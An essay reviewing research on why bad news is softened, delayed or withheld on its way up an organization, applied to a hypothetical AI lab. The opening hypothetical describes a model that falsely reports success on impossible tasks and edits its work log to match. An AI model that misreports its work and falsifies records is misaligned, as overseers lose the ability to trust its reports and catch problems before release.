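# How Bad News Is Softened, Delayed or Withheld on Its Way Up an Organization, and What This Predicts for AI Labs

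## What upward distortion is, and how layers come about

Upward distortion is any change that makes information less accurate on its way to a superior. The superior may get a milder version, a late one, a true but one-sided one, or nothing. Researchers have studied the problem since the early 1950s, at first in small laboratory groups and later in working organizations. It matters most for bad news, because people pass on bad news more slowly, less fully or less willingly than good news, a tendency that psychologists call the mum effect. Senior people in a large organization see little of the work themselves and make decisions based on what others tell them. If the errors in what they hear are all favorable, they will think things are going better than they are.

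This could matter a good deal at AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Their staff test new models for dangerous behavior before release, and the person who runs a test usually doesn't decide whether to release the model.

### A test result on its way up

Suppose a researcher at an AI lab is testing a model that the company plans to release in a week. She gives the model tasks it cannot complete and checks what it reports. In 12 of 200 runs, the model reports success and edits the log of its work to match. The previous model did this once in 200 runs. She does not know why the number has gone up, and the test may be at fault, but she thinks the chief executive should hear about it before the release. Four people stand between them: a team lead, a department head, a research director and a vice president.

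Suppose the team lead tells the department head that the model "shows some inaccurate self-reporting under artificial conditions". Nothing in that is false, but it no longer sounds alarming. This is *softening*, where the news arrives but is worded to sound less serious than it is. *Delay* can happen without any change in wording. The team lead wants to rerun the test first, and the department head saves the matter for Thursday's meeting, both of which are reasonable. But if the researcher and the four people above her each hold the message for a day and a half, it reaches the chief executive half a day after the release.

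In *selection*, the sender picks true facts that leave a false impression. The research director might correctly report that the model described its work honestly in 94 percent of runs (188 of 200), but leave out the previous model's figure of 99.5 percent. *Omission* is the plainest case. The vice president's weekly update to the chief executive covers the launch event, the price and the computing budget, but doesn't mention the test. Omission is also the hardest to catch from above, because it doesn't give the chief executive even a vague sentence to ask about.

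Upward distortion doesn't require lying, or even a bad motive. In *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*, a review for project managers, Barndt (1981) observes that people hold back important information for both conscious and nonconscious reasons. Project staff often can't see the whole project, so they may not know which of their facts have become important.

*Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) uses *voice* for the voluntary communication of suggestions, concerns, information about problems or work-related opinions to someone higher up, and *silence* for withholding them. The word "voluntary" matters because reporting the 12 runs may well be part of the researcher's job, while telling the department head that the release ought to wait probably is not, and nobody will reprimand her for keeping that opinion to herself. Silence must also be deliberate,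 since an employee who rarely speaks up may have nothing to raise. *Reading the Wind*, a study of how leaders' negative emotions affect employees, distinguishes this low voice from silence, in which the employee has a concern and consciously withholds it, so a manager cannot measure silence by counting how few complaints come in.

### Summarizing and distorting

A chief executive cannot read every test log, and would run the company badly if they tried. The economist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so an organization with a lot of information is short of attention. In his view, a new unit eases the burden on everyone else only if it "absorbs more information previously received by others than it produces". The same applies to a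 manager. A research director who forwarded everything from below would add a step to the chain without saving the vice president any time.

So most of what the researcher knows should disappear on the way up. An honest summary might read: "The model falsified its log in 12 of 200 runs, compared with 1 for the last model. The cause is unknown." That leaves out the prompts, the transcripts and the statistics, but is hardly longer than the softened version. An honest summary drops details because the reader does not need them for the decision at hand, whereas a distorted report drops some at least partly because the reader will not like them. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the result reversed. If the count had fallen from 12 to 1, the research director would surely have given both numbers.

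The older literature uses *filtering* to mean passing on some information and holding back the rest, which Barndt regards as normal and useful so long as nothing important gets lost. In two laboratory experiments from 1977, subjects acting out roles in research and development projects passed 54 and 65 percent of the available information to their supervisors. In a 1974 study with a simulated personnel department, the figure was 73 percent. Some of that loss may be good summarizing, but subjects also held back items that independent judges had marked as important beforehand. They passed on 63 and 77 percent of these items in the 1977 experiments and 72 percent in the 1974 study. The project subjects therefore favored important items somewhat, while the personnel subjects passed them on at practically the same rate as everything else.

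By these figures, a supervisor misses roughly a quarter or more of the important information at the first step. But the figures come from role-plays, and they are clearer evidence of poor summarizing than of distortion because they do not separate welcome items from unwelcome ones. To detect a bias toward good news, a study has to compare good and bad news of similar importance. Barndt cites 1978 work by the organizational psychologist Charles O'Reilly as evidence of a bias against unfavorable but important information, which persisted even where subordinates trusted their superior.

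### Why organizations add layers

The researcher's message has to pass through more than one supervisor. A *layer* is one level of authority in the chain from the person who knows something to the top, and a *handover* happens each time someone passes the message to the next person up. In *Types of Upward Communication and Organizational Characteristics in Japanese Firms*, Kato, Numagami and colleagues (2013) counted layers by asking middle managers how many people stood between them and the head of their business unit when they needed to pass on critical information through formal lines, then adding two, for the manager and the head. By that count, the invented lab has six layers and five handovers.

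Everyone from the department head upward is a *skip-level leader* for the researcher, a leader two or more levels above her. Such leaders can affect a message without handling it. In the 89 interviews behind *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, a study of a high-tech multinational, when employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they cited leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses. The researcher may trust her team lead completely and still hesitate to speak up because of something the vice president once said in a meeting.

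Organizations have layers mostly because one manager can supervise only so many people. The number of people who report directly to a manager is the manager's *span of control*, and an organization's typical span and headcount largely determine how many layers it has. *Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) gives the example of an organization with 600 front-line staff. If each manager supervises four people, the 600 need 150 supervisors, who need 38 managers, who need 10, who need 3, who need 1, for a total of 202 managers in five layers. If each manager supervises five people, the organization needs 150 managers in four layers.

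As a company grows, it needs more layers or wider spans. With a span of six throughout, five layers, including the front line, hold at most 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,555 people. To hire one more, the company must either widen somebody's span or add a sixth layer, which would make its chain as long as the one in the example. With a span of four, it would need the sixth layer at 342 people, and with a span of ten, only at 11,112. The number of layers therefore rises slowly with company size, roughly with its logarithm, and depends heavily on the span.

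Nobody has settled what the span should be. Meier and Bohte report that the management writer V. A. Graicunas argued for four in the 1930s, and Lyndall Urwick for six in 1956. Actual spans vary far more. In a survey of British industrial firms, the sociologist Joan Woodward found that chief executives had a median of six direct reports, while first-line supervisors in mass production averaged 50 and some had as many as 90. The Texas school districts that Meier and Bohte studied had 13.8 teachers to each administrator, and 2.4 school-level administrators to each administrator in the central office. Spans are seldom uniform within a hierarchy, and those near the top can be much narrower than those at the bottom, which makes the chain longer than the average span would suggest.

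Luther Gulick, a founder of the academic study of public administration, thought in 1937 that the number of people a manager can supervise depended on how varied their jobs are, how stable the organization is, and how physically spread out it is. New people need training and closer oversight, so turnover and hiring both lower that number. If Gulick was right, an organization that grows quickly adds layers of management both because it has more people to supervise and because each manager can supervise fewer of them.

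Cutting layers by widening managers' spans has a drawback, which Simon (1946) explained in *The Proverbs of Administration*. Textbooks of the time recommended narrow spans. They could as easily have recommended minimizing the number of levels a matter must pass through, and a large organization cannot do both. Simon set out two opposite but sensible-sounding proposals for the same small health department. The first has eleven employees reporting directly to the health officer, who is overwhelmed by detail, and recommends putting a chief inspector and a head nurse in between. The second starts from a department that already has these two posts, attributes delay and endless "review and re-review" to them, and recommends abolishing them. A narrow span sends every matter up through several officials and back down again, while a wide one weakens the manager's control over each subordinate. Similarly,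 removing a layer means bad news is handed over one fewer time, but the remaining managers have less time for each person who might bring it to them.

Firms tend to add layers as they grow. *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, by Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, finds that French manufacturers that expand substantially add layers, while those that expand only a little tend to keep their existing structure. Its layers are occupational categories, with smaller and better-paid groups toward the top, so they only approximate reporting lines. Size is not the whole explanation. *Hierarchy expansion* (2024), a summary of a study by the management scholars Megan Lawrence and Christopher Poliquin, emphasizes the need to coordinate people's work as a firm grows. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the study found that firms taking on a wider range of knowledge were less likely to add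 hierarchy if their employees had overlapping tasks or had worked together at a previous employer. People who already understand one another's work can coordinate without a manager. A firm that hires many specialists from different places has less of this shared understanding.

### The research behind these ideas

The earliest research was on upward communication. Harold Kelley in 1951 and Arthur Cohen in 1958 set up artificial hierarchies in the laboratory and found that people stuck in low positions sent more irrelevant material upward. In 1962 William Read studied industrial firms and linked subordinates' ambition for promotion to less accurate reports. In 1970 Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, working in social psychology, named the mum effect, a name Kato and colleagues trace to the phrase "Mum about Undesirable Messages". In 2000 Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken shifted the focus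 from individuals to the whole workforce. They used the term *organizational silence* for the widespread withholding of concerns by employees who share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or useless. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) followed up with interviews of 40 employees, 34 of whom had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. The interviewers hoped to learn about employees' "implicit theories" of speaking up. In 2011 James Detert and Amy Edmondson studied these directly as *implicit voice theories*, their name for the assumptions employees rarely question about which situations make it dangerous or inappropriate to speak up.

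The first two of these lines, on upward communication and the mum effect, mostly study one sender and one receiver. Their results apply much more directly to the researcher and her team lead than to the research director, who never saw the logs and has to decide what to do with somebody else's bad news. There is less evidence about that longer chain. Reitzig and Maciejovsky write in *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm* that little is known about how hierarchy affects managers' willingness to pass information up. Theories also disagree. Information economists expect middle managers in taller hierarchies to pass more suggestions upward, while organizational psychologists expect hierarchy to make them afraid of being judged.

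## Why people hesitate to deliver bad news

In everyday life it is hard to tell whether someone held back news because it was bad or because they disliked the recipient, were partly to blame, or expected to suffer for passing it on. Rosen and Tesser designed their 1970 experiment to remove these complications. According to *The MUM Effect*, an overview by the consultancy The Decision Lab, participants thought they had signed up to compare deodorants. While they worked, some overheard that a Glen Lester should call home immediately because there was very bad news for him, and others overheard that the news was very good. The experimenters then left, supposedly to look for Lester, and soon an actor playing him came in.

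Nobody had asked the participants to pass anything on. Rosen and Tesser recorded whether the participants told Lester about the call, whether they told him what kind of news to expect, and whether they did so without prompting. According to Propaganda for Change's *Stay away from bad news!* (2014), a student summary of the experiment, if participants left something out, Lester waited about a minute and then said he was anxious about the call, which gave them a second chance to tell him.

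Of the 36 participants, 35 told Lester about the call. Nine of those with good news gave him the whole message as soon as he came in, compared with two of those with bad news. By the end, 82 percent of those with good news had told him it was good, while 26 percent of those with bad news had told him it was bad (consistent with 14 of 17 people and 5 of 19). Most people with bad news therefore told Lester to call home without saying that the news was bad. Both groups felt equally responsible for delivering the message and were confident that they had understood it, so confusion does not explain the gap. The omission did Lester little harm, since he would learn the rest from his family within minutes, but a manager who gets an incomplete message may have no one else to ask.

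In 1971, Rosen, Tesser and a colleague studied real decisions at an agency that gave aid to disabled people. Staff took longer to tell applicants about a refusal than about an approval. This is weak evidence of reluctance, because refusals may take longer for routine reasons, such as extra paperwork.

### Reluctance about bad news or eagerness about good news

Both studies compared bad news only with good news, so they can't show whether people are slow to share bad news, quick to share good news, or both. The motives for each need not be related. In *A Self-Presentational Approach to Transmission of Good and Bad News* (2007), Uysal and Oner-Ozkan warned against assuming that people withhold bad news for the opposite of the reasons they share good news.

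To separate the two, an experiment needs some news that is neither good nor bad. For his 2008 dissertation, *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, the communication researcher Jayson Dibble paired up 228 students. One student in each pair took a fake test of how well they read body language. The other, the sender, typed the answers into a laptop and clicked a button to see the score while the test-taker waited across the desk. The score was a random number between 10 and 90, shown beside a scale from "inferior" to "superior". Dibble measured how long the sender took to start speaking after the score appeared.

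Senders began to speak after 2.15 seconds on average when the score was high, 2.79 seconds when it was middling and 3.85 seconds when it was low. They also rated themselves more reluctant as the score fell, from 1.75 to 2.70 to 4.48 on a seven-point scale. Dibble and Timothy Levine, who published the experiment as *Breaking Good and Bad News* (2010), took these results as a sign of both reluctance to give bad news and eagerness to give good news.

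Senders slowed down steadily as the score fell, with no threshold where the news became "bad" and hesitation began. Low scores added 1.06 seconds to the delay for a middling score, and high scores took off 0.64. Senders considered a middling score fairly good news, rating it 4.94 out of 7, against 6.57 for a high score and 2.43 for a low one. Each point lower on that scale went with about 0.4 seconds more delay, both above and below the middling score, so the larger change for low scores doesn't show that reluctance was the larger part of the effect. If people at work behave the same way, mediocre results will also reach a manager later than good ones.

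### Protecting oneself or sparing the recipient

People may hesitate to deliver bad news because they fear looking heartless or being blamed. They may also find it unpleasant to watch someone take the news, or want to spare the person pain. The Decision Lab adds that people are often unsure whether it is their place to deliver the news. This uncertainty could have played a part in the Lester experiment, where a stranger's family trouble was arguably none of the participants' business.

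In 1987 Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested whether people hesitate to deliver bad news because of how they will look to others. Their participants had to give an actor the result of an intelligence test. Some believed the actor could see them, and others believed they were out of sight. As Dibble recounts, the participants who had to report a failure and believed they were visible took the longest, and the other three groups did not differ reliably from one another. If people hesitated because delivering bad news made them feel bad, they should have hesitated out of sight as well. Bond and Anderson concluded that people hesitate as a public display, to avoid seeming callous and cruel.

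Concern about the impression they make cannot fully explain why people hold back bad news, because they also do it when they will never meet the recipient. For the 1979 study *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt as if they had been lost. Finders had little reason to worry about how mailing a card would make them look, yet they mailed more of the cards with favorable messages than of those with unfavorable ones. The difference appeared only for important messages, and not in Madrid.

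Bond and Anderson's participants were also strangers to the person they reported to. Dibble suspected that people worry about their image with strangers and about feelings with friends. In another experiment for his dissertation, 165 women each marked a fake test and gave the result to either a close friend or a stranger. Including the time spent marking, they took an average of 137 seconds to report a low score and 100 to report a high one. Women reporting a low score took 143 seconds with a stranger and 130 with a friend, but that difference could easily be chance, so we can conclude little about motives from the experiment.

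Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students directly about their motives. He recruited 360 and analyzed answers from the 309 who correctly remembered a key detail of the story they had read. In the story, a very close friend needed 75 percent on an exam to graduate on time but missed the class when the professor returned it. The reader happened to see the friend's score, and the friend then asked about it in person, by text message or by email. Students who read that the friend had failed rated their reluctance to share the score at 5.44 out of 7, compared with 2.27 for those who read that the friend had passed.

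Of the worries Dibble examined, fear of distressing the friend was by far the strongest predictor of this reluctance, with a standardized coefficient of .79. The coefficient for fear of being blamed was only .12, and fear of making a bad impression had no reliable effect. It also made no difference whether the friend had asked face to face or by email. If people were only performing reluctance, they should have shown more of it face to face.

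This does not overturn Bond and Anderson's result. They timed what people did with strangers, while Dibble asked people how they thought they would feel with a close friend, who already knows them well and could hardly blame them for a failed exam. Bond and Anderson had also pointed out that people who want to seem caring will say on a questionnaire that they kept quiet out of care. Probably both motives are real and the balance depends on the relationship, which at work is usually somewhere between stranger and close friend. Which motive is stronger matters in practice, because hiding the sender's name would ease a fear of being judged but would do little for someone who doesn't want to upset the recipient.

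The medium may also affect what people say more than how they feel. Dibble cites a 1999 experiment by Sussman and Sproull in which people who delivered bad news by email gave it more fully and with less distortion than those who delivered it in person.

### Politeness and finding the words

People may pause before giving bad news out of politeness, because a pause warns the listener and shows that the speaker takes no pleasure in the news. They may also need more time to plan what to say. *Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble and Wisner, 2015) tested both explanations in two experiments, with 135 and 138 participants. Some speakers had a script and others chose their own words. A script removes most of the need to plan, so any remaining delay must have another cause. Both experiments supported the politeness explanation, but only the second also supported planning, which may therefore account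 for some of the delay.

Politeness does no harm as long as it doesn't obscure the facts. In *Attachment Styles and Communication of Displeasing Truths*, people had to tell another participant about a poor score in a game. Saying "unfortunately, you got 3" was kind and accurate, but saying "you got 3, I think" made a known fact sound uncertain. Others called the scores irrelevant, or asked whether the researcher had already told the person, which left the job to someone else.

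Dibble saw something similar in the videotapes of the women who reported scores to friends and strangers. Eleven of them openly questioned whether the test was valid, and all eleven had a low score to deliver. Women delivering low scores also said much more often that they had double-checked their marking, although this was an informal observation. Dibble suggests that people guard against the more embarrassing mistake, since wrongly telling someone that they are socially awkward is worse for both people than wrongly telling them that they are fine.

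This kind of one-sided checking can bias what an organization hears even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose a company tests 100 products, half of them faulty, with a test that gives the wrong answer one time in ten. A single round produces, on average, 5 false alarms and 5 false all-clears. Now suppose staff repeat the test whenever it finds a fault and go by the second result. The averages become 0.5 false alarms and 9.5 false all-clears. The total number of mistakes is the same, but nearly all of them now make the products look better than they are. The team lead who wants to rerun a worrying test before reporting it is being careful, but she would be more careful if she also reran some of the reassuring ones.

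### Whether people dislike the messenger

Earlier research had found that people think badly of those who give them negative feedback. *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, points out that this could be justified, since a reviewer might be biased. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) therefore studied messengers who had no influence over the news. In the first of its eleven experiments, someone told participants the outcome of a random drawing, and participants found that person less likable if the outcome was bad. In a later experiment, bad news made participants dislike the messenger but not a bystander.

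John and colleagues think that people dislike messengers partly because they want to make sense of chance events and look for someone to connect them with. Several of their results fit this explanation. Participants disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected, and those who disliked the messenger more also tended to suspect bad motives. The dislike weakened when participants learned that the messenger meant well. The finding about surprise suggests that delay could make matters worse. If a manager has heard only good news for months, the first bad report will come as a shock, and the manager may judge the person who brings it more harshly than someone who had raised the problem early.

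Many doctors find it hard to give bad news, even though it is a regular part of their job. *Physicians' Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice* describes doctors who play down a grave diagnosis for fear that the patient will lose hope, and cites studies in which doctors reported anxiety, guilt and exhaustion after such conversations. In a 2001 survey that Dibble cites, physicians said the stress often lasted from several hours to three days or more.

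### How silence can sustain itself

If listeners take delivering bad news as a sign of bad character, a whole group may keep quiet even when its members would be better off speaking up. In *Social Preferences, Trust, and Communication when the Truth Hurts*, Gehle and von Siemens (2024) used a mathematical model, not an experiment, to work out when this can happen.

In the model, a speaker learns something painful that would help a listener make a decision. Revealing it causes the listener a loss *p* but leads to the right choice, which gives each of them *h*. If all speakers keep such news to themselves, the listener makes a safe choice and each gets a smaller amount, *m*. The listener then decides whether to trust the speaker with a sum *w*, which is multiplied by *k* when handed over. Compassionate speakers share the money fairly and dislike hurting the listener, with *β* measuring how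 much, while selfish speakers keep everything. The listener cannot tell which type the speaker is, but treats bad news as a sign of selfishness and withholds trust from anyone who delivers it.

Silence holds if neither type of speaker would gain by breaking it:

- for a selfish speaker, *kw* ≥ *h* − *m*
- for a compassionate speaker, *βp* + ½(*k* − 1)*w* ≥ *h* − *m*

The left-hand side is what the speaker loses by telling the truth, and the right-hand side is the benefit of a better decision. Suppose *h* is 20, *m* is 12, *w* is 4 and *k* is 3. The speaker then gains 8 from telling the truth. A selfish speaker would lose 12 by forfeiting the listener's trust, so they stay silent. A compassionate speaker would lose only 4, because they planned to share the money anyway, plus the discomfort of causing pain, *βp*. If that discomfort is below 4, the compassionate speaker tells the truth, which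 ends the silence. So trustworthy people can be more tempted to speak up than selfish ones, because they have less to gain from being trusted.

Silence is stable if the discomfort is 4 or more, but openness can be stable with the same numbers. When everyone delivers bad news, delivering it is no sign of selfishness, so it doesn't reduce trust. A compassionate speaker will then speak up as long as the discomfort is no greater than the difference in value between a right choice and a wrong one, which is 20 if a wrong choice is worth nothing. The same people could therefore settle into either habit if the discomfort is between 4 and 20. Gehle and von Siemens add that a group may stay silent because its members wrongly believe that bad news destroys trust. Since they never speak up, they never find out that they are wrong. The model does not show how often this happens in real groups.

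### What these studies leave out

In most of these experiments, the sender and the recipient were students of equal rank, and usually strangers. The recipient could not fire the sender, block a promotion or hand out a worse assignment. Where the ranks differed, the sender usually held the higher one. The staff of the disability agency had power over the applicants, and in a 2006 study that Dibble cites, school principals hesitated to give feedback to teachers who were performing poorly. People can evidently be reluctant to deliver bad news even when the recipient is not their superior, but these studies cannot show how much more reluctant they become when the recipient is their boss.

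The reluctance also depends on whom the news affects. *Bad News Transmission as a Function of the Definitiveness of Consequences* (Weenig, Groenenboom and Wilke, 2001) notes that research on rumors suggests people are sometimes less reluctant to pass on bad news. The Decision Lab reports a study in which people were more likely to share bad news than good news with a bystander. Many colleagues could therefore know about a problem before anyone tells the manager responsible for it.

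Bisel, Messersmith and Kelley use a separate term, the *hierarchical mum effect*, for subordinates' reluctance to disagree with their supervisors, which leads them to say nothing or answer vaguely. An employee with bad news for a boss may feel the same reluctance as Dibble's students, and may also fear for their job or doubt that speaking up will change anything.

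## Unspoken beliefs about when speaking up is unsafe

Some employees withhold bad news even from a boss who asks for it and has never punished anyone for bringing it. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, traced part of this silence to employees' unspoken beliefs about speaking up. An employee can hold such a belief about bosses in general and apply it to one who has done nothing to justify it.

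### What makes a belief implicit

Knoll, Neves and colleagues explain in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* that people can describe their implicit beliefs if they think about them, but don't notice these beliefs affecting what they do. For example, many employees could tell an interviewer that it is unwise to contradict their boss in front of the boss's own boss. In a meeting with both of them, the same employees may never even consider contradicting their boss.

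These beliefs are if-then rules that link a mental picture of a type of person, such as someone in charge, to a routine for dealing with that person. For example, if the person in charge designed a process, employees should keep criticism of it to themselves. Such rules save effort, because nobody can weigh every remark from scratch. But once people have learned a rule, they follow it automatically and stop checking for exceptions, such as a boss who welcomes criticism.

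Detert and Edmondson proposed that people learn when speaking up is unsafe from parents, teachers and coaches, well before their first job. That is plausible, but Knoll and colleagues knew of no long-term study that had followed these beliefs as they formed. Knoll and colleagues think people also learn them at work. Suppose a manager snaps at someone who questions a deadline in a team meeting. The others talk it over at lunch and agree to raise such concerns in private. A few months later nobody discusses it, because everyone knows what to do, and newcomers pick up the habit without hearing the reason.

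Milliken and colleagues heard about similar lessons in their interviews. A woman at a financial services firm knew that someone else had raised the same issue with the boss and been told, "you got what you deserved". She concluded that speaking up would get her nowhere and only make her look bad. Of the 34 people who had felt unable to raise something, 26 thought colleagues knew about the issue and were uneasy about raising it too.

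### The five beliefs

Detert and Edmondson's questionnaire covers five beliefs. The researcher at the AI lab, whose model falsified its log in 12 of 200 runs, could hold any of them:

- **The boss will take criticism of a project personally.** People with this belief expect whoever created a process to take offense when others suggest changes. If the team lead designed the model's training, the researcher may worry that her result will sound like an attack on it.
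- **You need solid data or a solution first.** One survey statement reads, "Presenting underdeveloped, under-researched ideas to your group is never a good idea." The researcher doesn't know why the number has gone up, so she keeps the result to herself until she does.
- **Don't bypass the boss.** This belief rules out showing up the boss in front of more senior people. One statement warns against asking a question in front of the boss's boss if the boss may not know the answer. When the department head sits in on the team's weekly meeting, the researcher leaves out the 12 runs.
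- **Don't embarrass the boss in public.** Here the audience can be anyone, including the boss's own team. The boss should hear of a problem in private and have time to prepare. The researcher waits for her next one-to-one meeting, although it falls after the release.
- **Speaking up harms a career.** People with this belief expect to pay for pointing out problems with a worse evaluation or a lost promotion. The researcher has a performance review next month and decides to say nothing before then.

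Several of these beliefs would be sensible advice in many situations. A boss who hears about a problem in private has time to look into it, and raising concerns before checking them fully wastes people's time. The fear of consequences also has some basis, since John and colleagues found that people dislike messengers who had no part in the bad news. The questionnaire measures how strongly people hold a belief but doesn't test whether it is true where they work. The beliefs do the most harm when people apply them to everything, including urgent results.

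If the researcher tells only her team lead, in private, whether the news goes any further depends on the team lead, and nobody else knows there was anything to pass on. The team lead and the department head may hold the same beliefs about their own bosses, so each could hold the news back until there is better data. This is a guess, because the research on these beliefs covers individual employees and their teams, not longer chains of command.

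### How well the beliefs predict silence

Detert and Edmondson developed the idea in four studies. They first interviewed employees at a large corporation, who hesitated to speak up even with suggestions meant to help the company. The employees' reasons suggested that they were following fairly specific rules. Detert and Edmondson then used a survey to examine whether the same rules existed more widely. In the third and fourth studies, they developed the questionnaire, which has 20 statements, four for each belief. People's answers improved predictions of who stayed silent, even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for personality, attitudes and the workplace.

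Knoll and colleagues had less success linking the beliefs to what leaders do. They found that employees' memories of relevant behavior by leaders had only a small effect on their later beliefs, and that the beliefs did not explain why people with open leaders were less silent. This is roughly what one would expect if people formed the beliefs long before they met their current boss.

*Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) also found that the beliefs were stable. In one study, prompting people to feel fear or anger did not change their scores for these beliefs. In another, across four organizations, people in the same team were no more alike in their beliefs than people in different teams, and Glassenberg concluded that the workplace has little effect on the beliefs. The beliefs predicted who withheld information, even after accounting for personality and the workplace.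 They also seemed to partly explain why people who dislike conflict stay silent.

In a third study by Glassenberg, which used written scenarios, the beliefs failed to predict speaking up. Glassenberg concluded afterwards that the scenarios had measured willingness to help someone instead. That may be right, but the explanation deserves less weight because it came after the prediction failed.

Knoll and colleagues disagree with Glassenberg about teams. They asked 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organizations in Portugal to rate ten of the 20 statements from 1 to 7. Team membership accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in people's beliefs. The beliefs were 0.21 points weaker for each extra point of openness in a team's manager. An organization's general climate for speaking up was not reliably linked to the beliefs, although the survey reached only about 11 people per organization,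 which is few for judging a whole organization.

The two findings may differ less than they seem to, because even in Portugal most of the variation was among members of the same team. The clustering doesn't prove that teams teach their members what to believe, since cautious people may join the same teams or be the ones who stay.

The Portuguese survey also suggests why a welcoming manager may not be enough. Respondents reported how far two reasons for keeping quiet had applied to them in the past six weeks: fear of the consequences, and a feeling that nothing would change anyway. Each extra point of openness in a manager went with 0.75 points less of the resigned silence, but only 0.49 points less of the fearful kind. At the same level of openness, each extra point on the scale of unspoken beliefs went with 0.59 points more fearful silence, but only 0.42 points more resigned silence. An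 open manager may therefore find it easier to persuade people that speaking up is worthwhile than that it is safe.

Once Knoll and colleagues took the beliefs into account, the figures for openness fell only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.69 and from 0.49 to 0.40. So if open managers reduce silence, they seem to do it mostly without changing these beliefs. But the survey took place at one point in time, and employees who are anxious for some other reason might both agree with the gloomy statements and report more silence.

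Combining the five beliefs into a single score is also questionable. Among members of the same team in Portugal, only three clearly went together: that bosses take criticism personally, that one must not bypass them, and that speaking up harms a career. The other two, about solid data and public embarrassment, may reflect conscientiousness or good manners as much as fear. Knoll and colleagues add that a single strong belief could be enough to keep someone silent, and an average would hide it.

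### What supervisors notice

In all the survey findings from Portugal, the same people reported both their beliefs and their silence. *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations* (Starbuck, 2016) used supervisors' ratings as well as employees' own ratings to measure how much people spoke up to their leaders. The study covered 1,032 employees of an investment firm, 336 of them supervisors.

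The overall belief score and four of the five beliefs predicted how much employees said they spoke up. Only the fifth belief, about not embarrassing the boss in public, predicted how much supervisors said employees spoke up. The only other significant result for supervisors' ratings was a combined effect of the belief about solid data and employees' confidence in their own creativity. These two results need some caution. If Starbuck tested each belief alone and in combination with each of the study's two measures of self-confidence, that makes 15 tests, and chance alone would produce about one significant result at the usual threshold.

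The simplest explanation for the gap is that self-ratings exaggerate the link. People who think of themselves as cautious will tend to agree that speaking up is risky and to report that they rarely do it, however often they actually speak up. But supervisors' ratings can also be biased. In a 2023 review of research on voice and silence, Morrison reports that supervisors give high-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status employees do it more often. Errors like this would weaken even a real link between the beliefs and supervisors' ratings.

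Both of Starbuck's measures concern speaking up, whereas Detert and Edmondson set out to explain silence. Supervisors can't rate what employees keep back, so researchers studying silence mostly have to rely on what employees report. Starbuck's results suggest that this reliance may make the beliefs look more powerful than they are. If the beliefs greatly reduced what bosses hear, the supervisors' ratings would probably have shown a larger effect. A stronger test would compare the problems employees know about with the problems their boss has heard about.

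### Fear and futility

The five beliefs are all about speaking up being risky or improper. People may also keep quiet because they think speaking up will change nothing, which is called *futility*. Futility needs a different remedy, because a promise not to punish anyone does little for an employee who expects to be ignored.

Milliken and colleagues asked their 40 interviewees why they had kept quiet. Twelve feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 11 feared damaging a relationship. Ten thought speaking up would be futile, nine feared retaliation such as losing a job or promotion, and eight didn't want to upset or harm someone else. Futility came up about as often as any single fear. Many interviewees gave more than one reason, so these numbers overlap. The interviewees were part-time business students at one American university, mostly young and new to their careers, and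 they were recalling past events. Thirteen mentioned their own inexperience or low rank, which might come up less often among older staff.

People feared being labeled a "troublemaker" mainly because of what would follow. Colleagues stop trusting the person and leave them out of discussions. The person then gets less cooperation, does the job less well and misses out on promotion. This can happen without managers punishing anyone, so a rule against retaliation would not prevent it.

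Milliken and colleagues compare deciding whether to speak up to weighing expected benefits against expected harms. In a simplified version, an employee speaks up if *pb* > *h*, where *p* is the chance that speaking up will change something, *b* is what the change would be worth to the employee, and *h* is the expected harm to the employee. Fear raises *h*, and a sense of futility lowers *p*. If *b* is 10, *p* is 0.5 and *h* is 8, the employee stays silent because the expected benefit is only 5. Halving *h* to 4 would be enough to get the employee to speak. But if *p* is only 0.1, the expected benefit is 1, and the employee stays silent even when *h* is 4.

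Real decisions are less orderly than this calculation. Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear, so they may overestimate the danger of speaking up. Someone who follows an implicit rule may not do the calculation at all.

An employee can both speak up more and withhold more than a colleague, although the formula suggests that whatever increases one reduces the other. Speaking up and silence are exact opposites only for a single issue. Suppose one employee notices ten problems and reports six, while another notices two and reports one. The first speaks up more but also withholds more, keeping quiet about four problems rather than one. In *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of only −.15 between the two.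 Differences in how much people speak up therefore account for only about 2 percent of the differences in how much they withhold. A manager who hears about many problems can't assume that employees are withholding few.

The meta-analysis also compared two possible causes of silence and speaking up. *Psychological safety* is the sense that one can speak up without being punished or humiliated, and *perceived impact* is the sense that doing so can change something. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Psych Safety's summary of the study, reports that safety accounted for 85 percent of the explained variation in silence and impact for 11 percent. For speaking up, impact accounted for 67 percent of the explained variation and safety for 28 percent. These figures exclude the variation that the analysis could not explain, and much of the difference between people may have other causes.

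Sherf and colleagues explain the pattern by what motivates people. People speak up to achieve something, so whether they do depends most on whether they think they can achieve it, while silence is a way to avoid harm and depends most on whether they feel threatened. A study that questioned the same people repeatedly over six months gave similar results. It also found that speaking up or staying silent did not predict how safe or influential people felt later, which supports the idea that the feelings come first.

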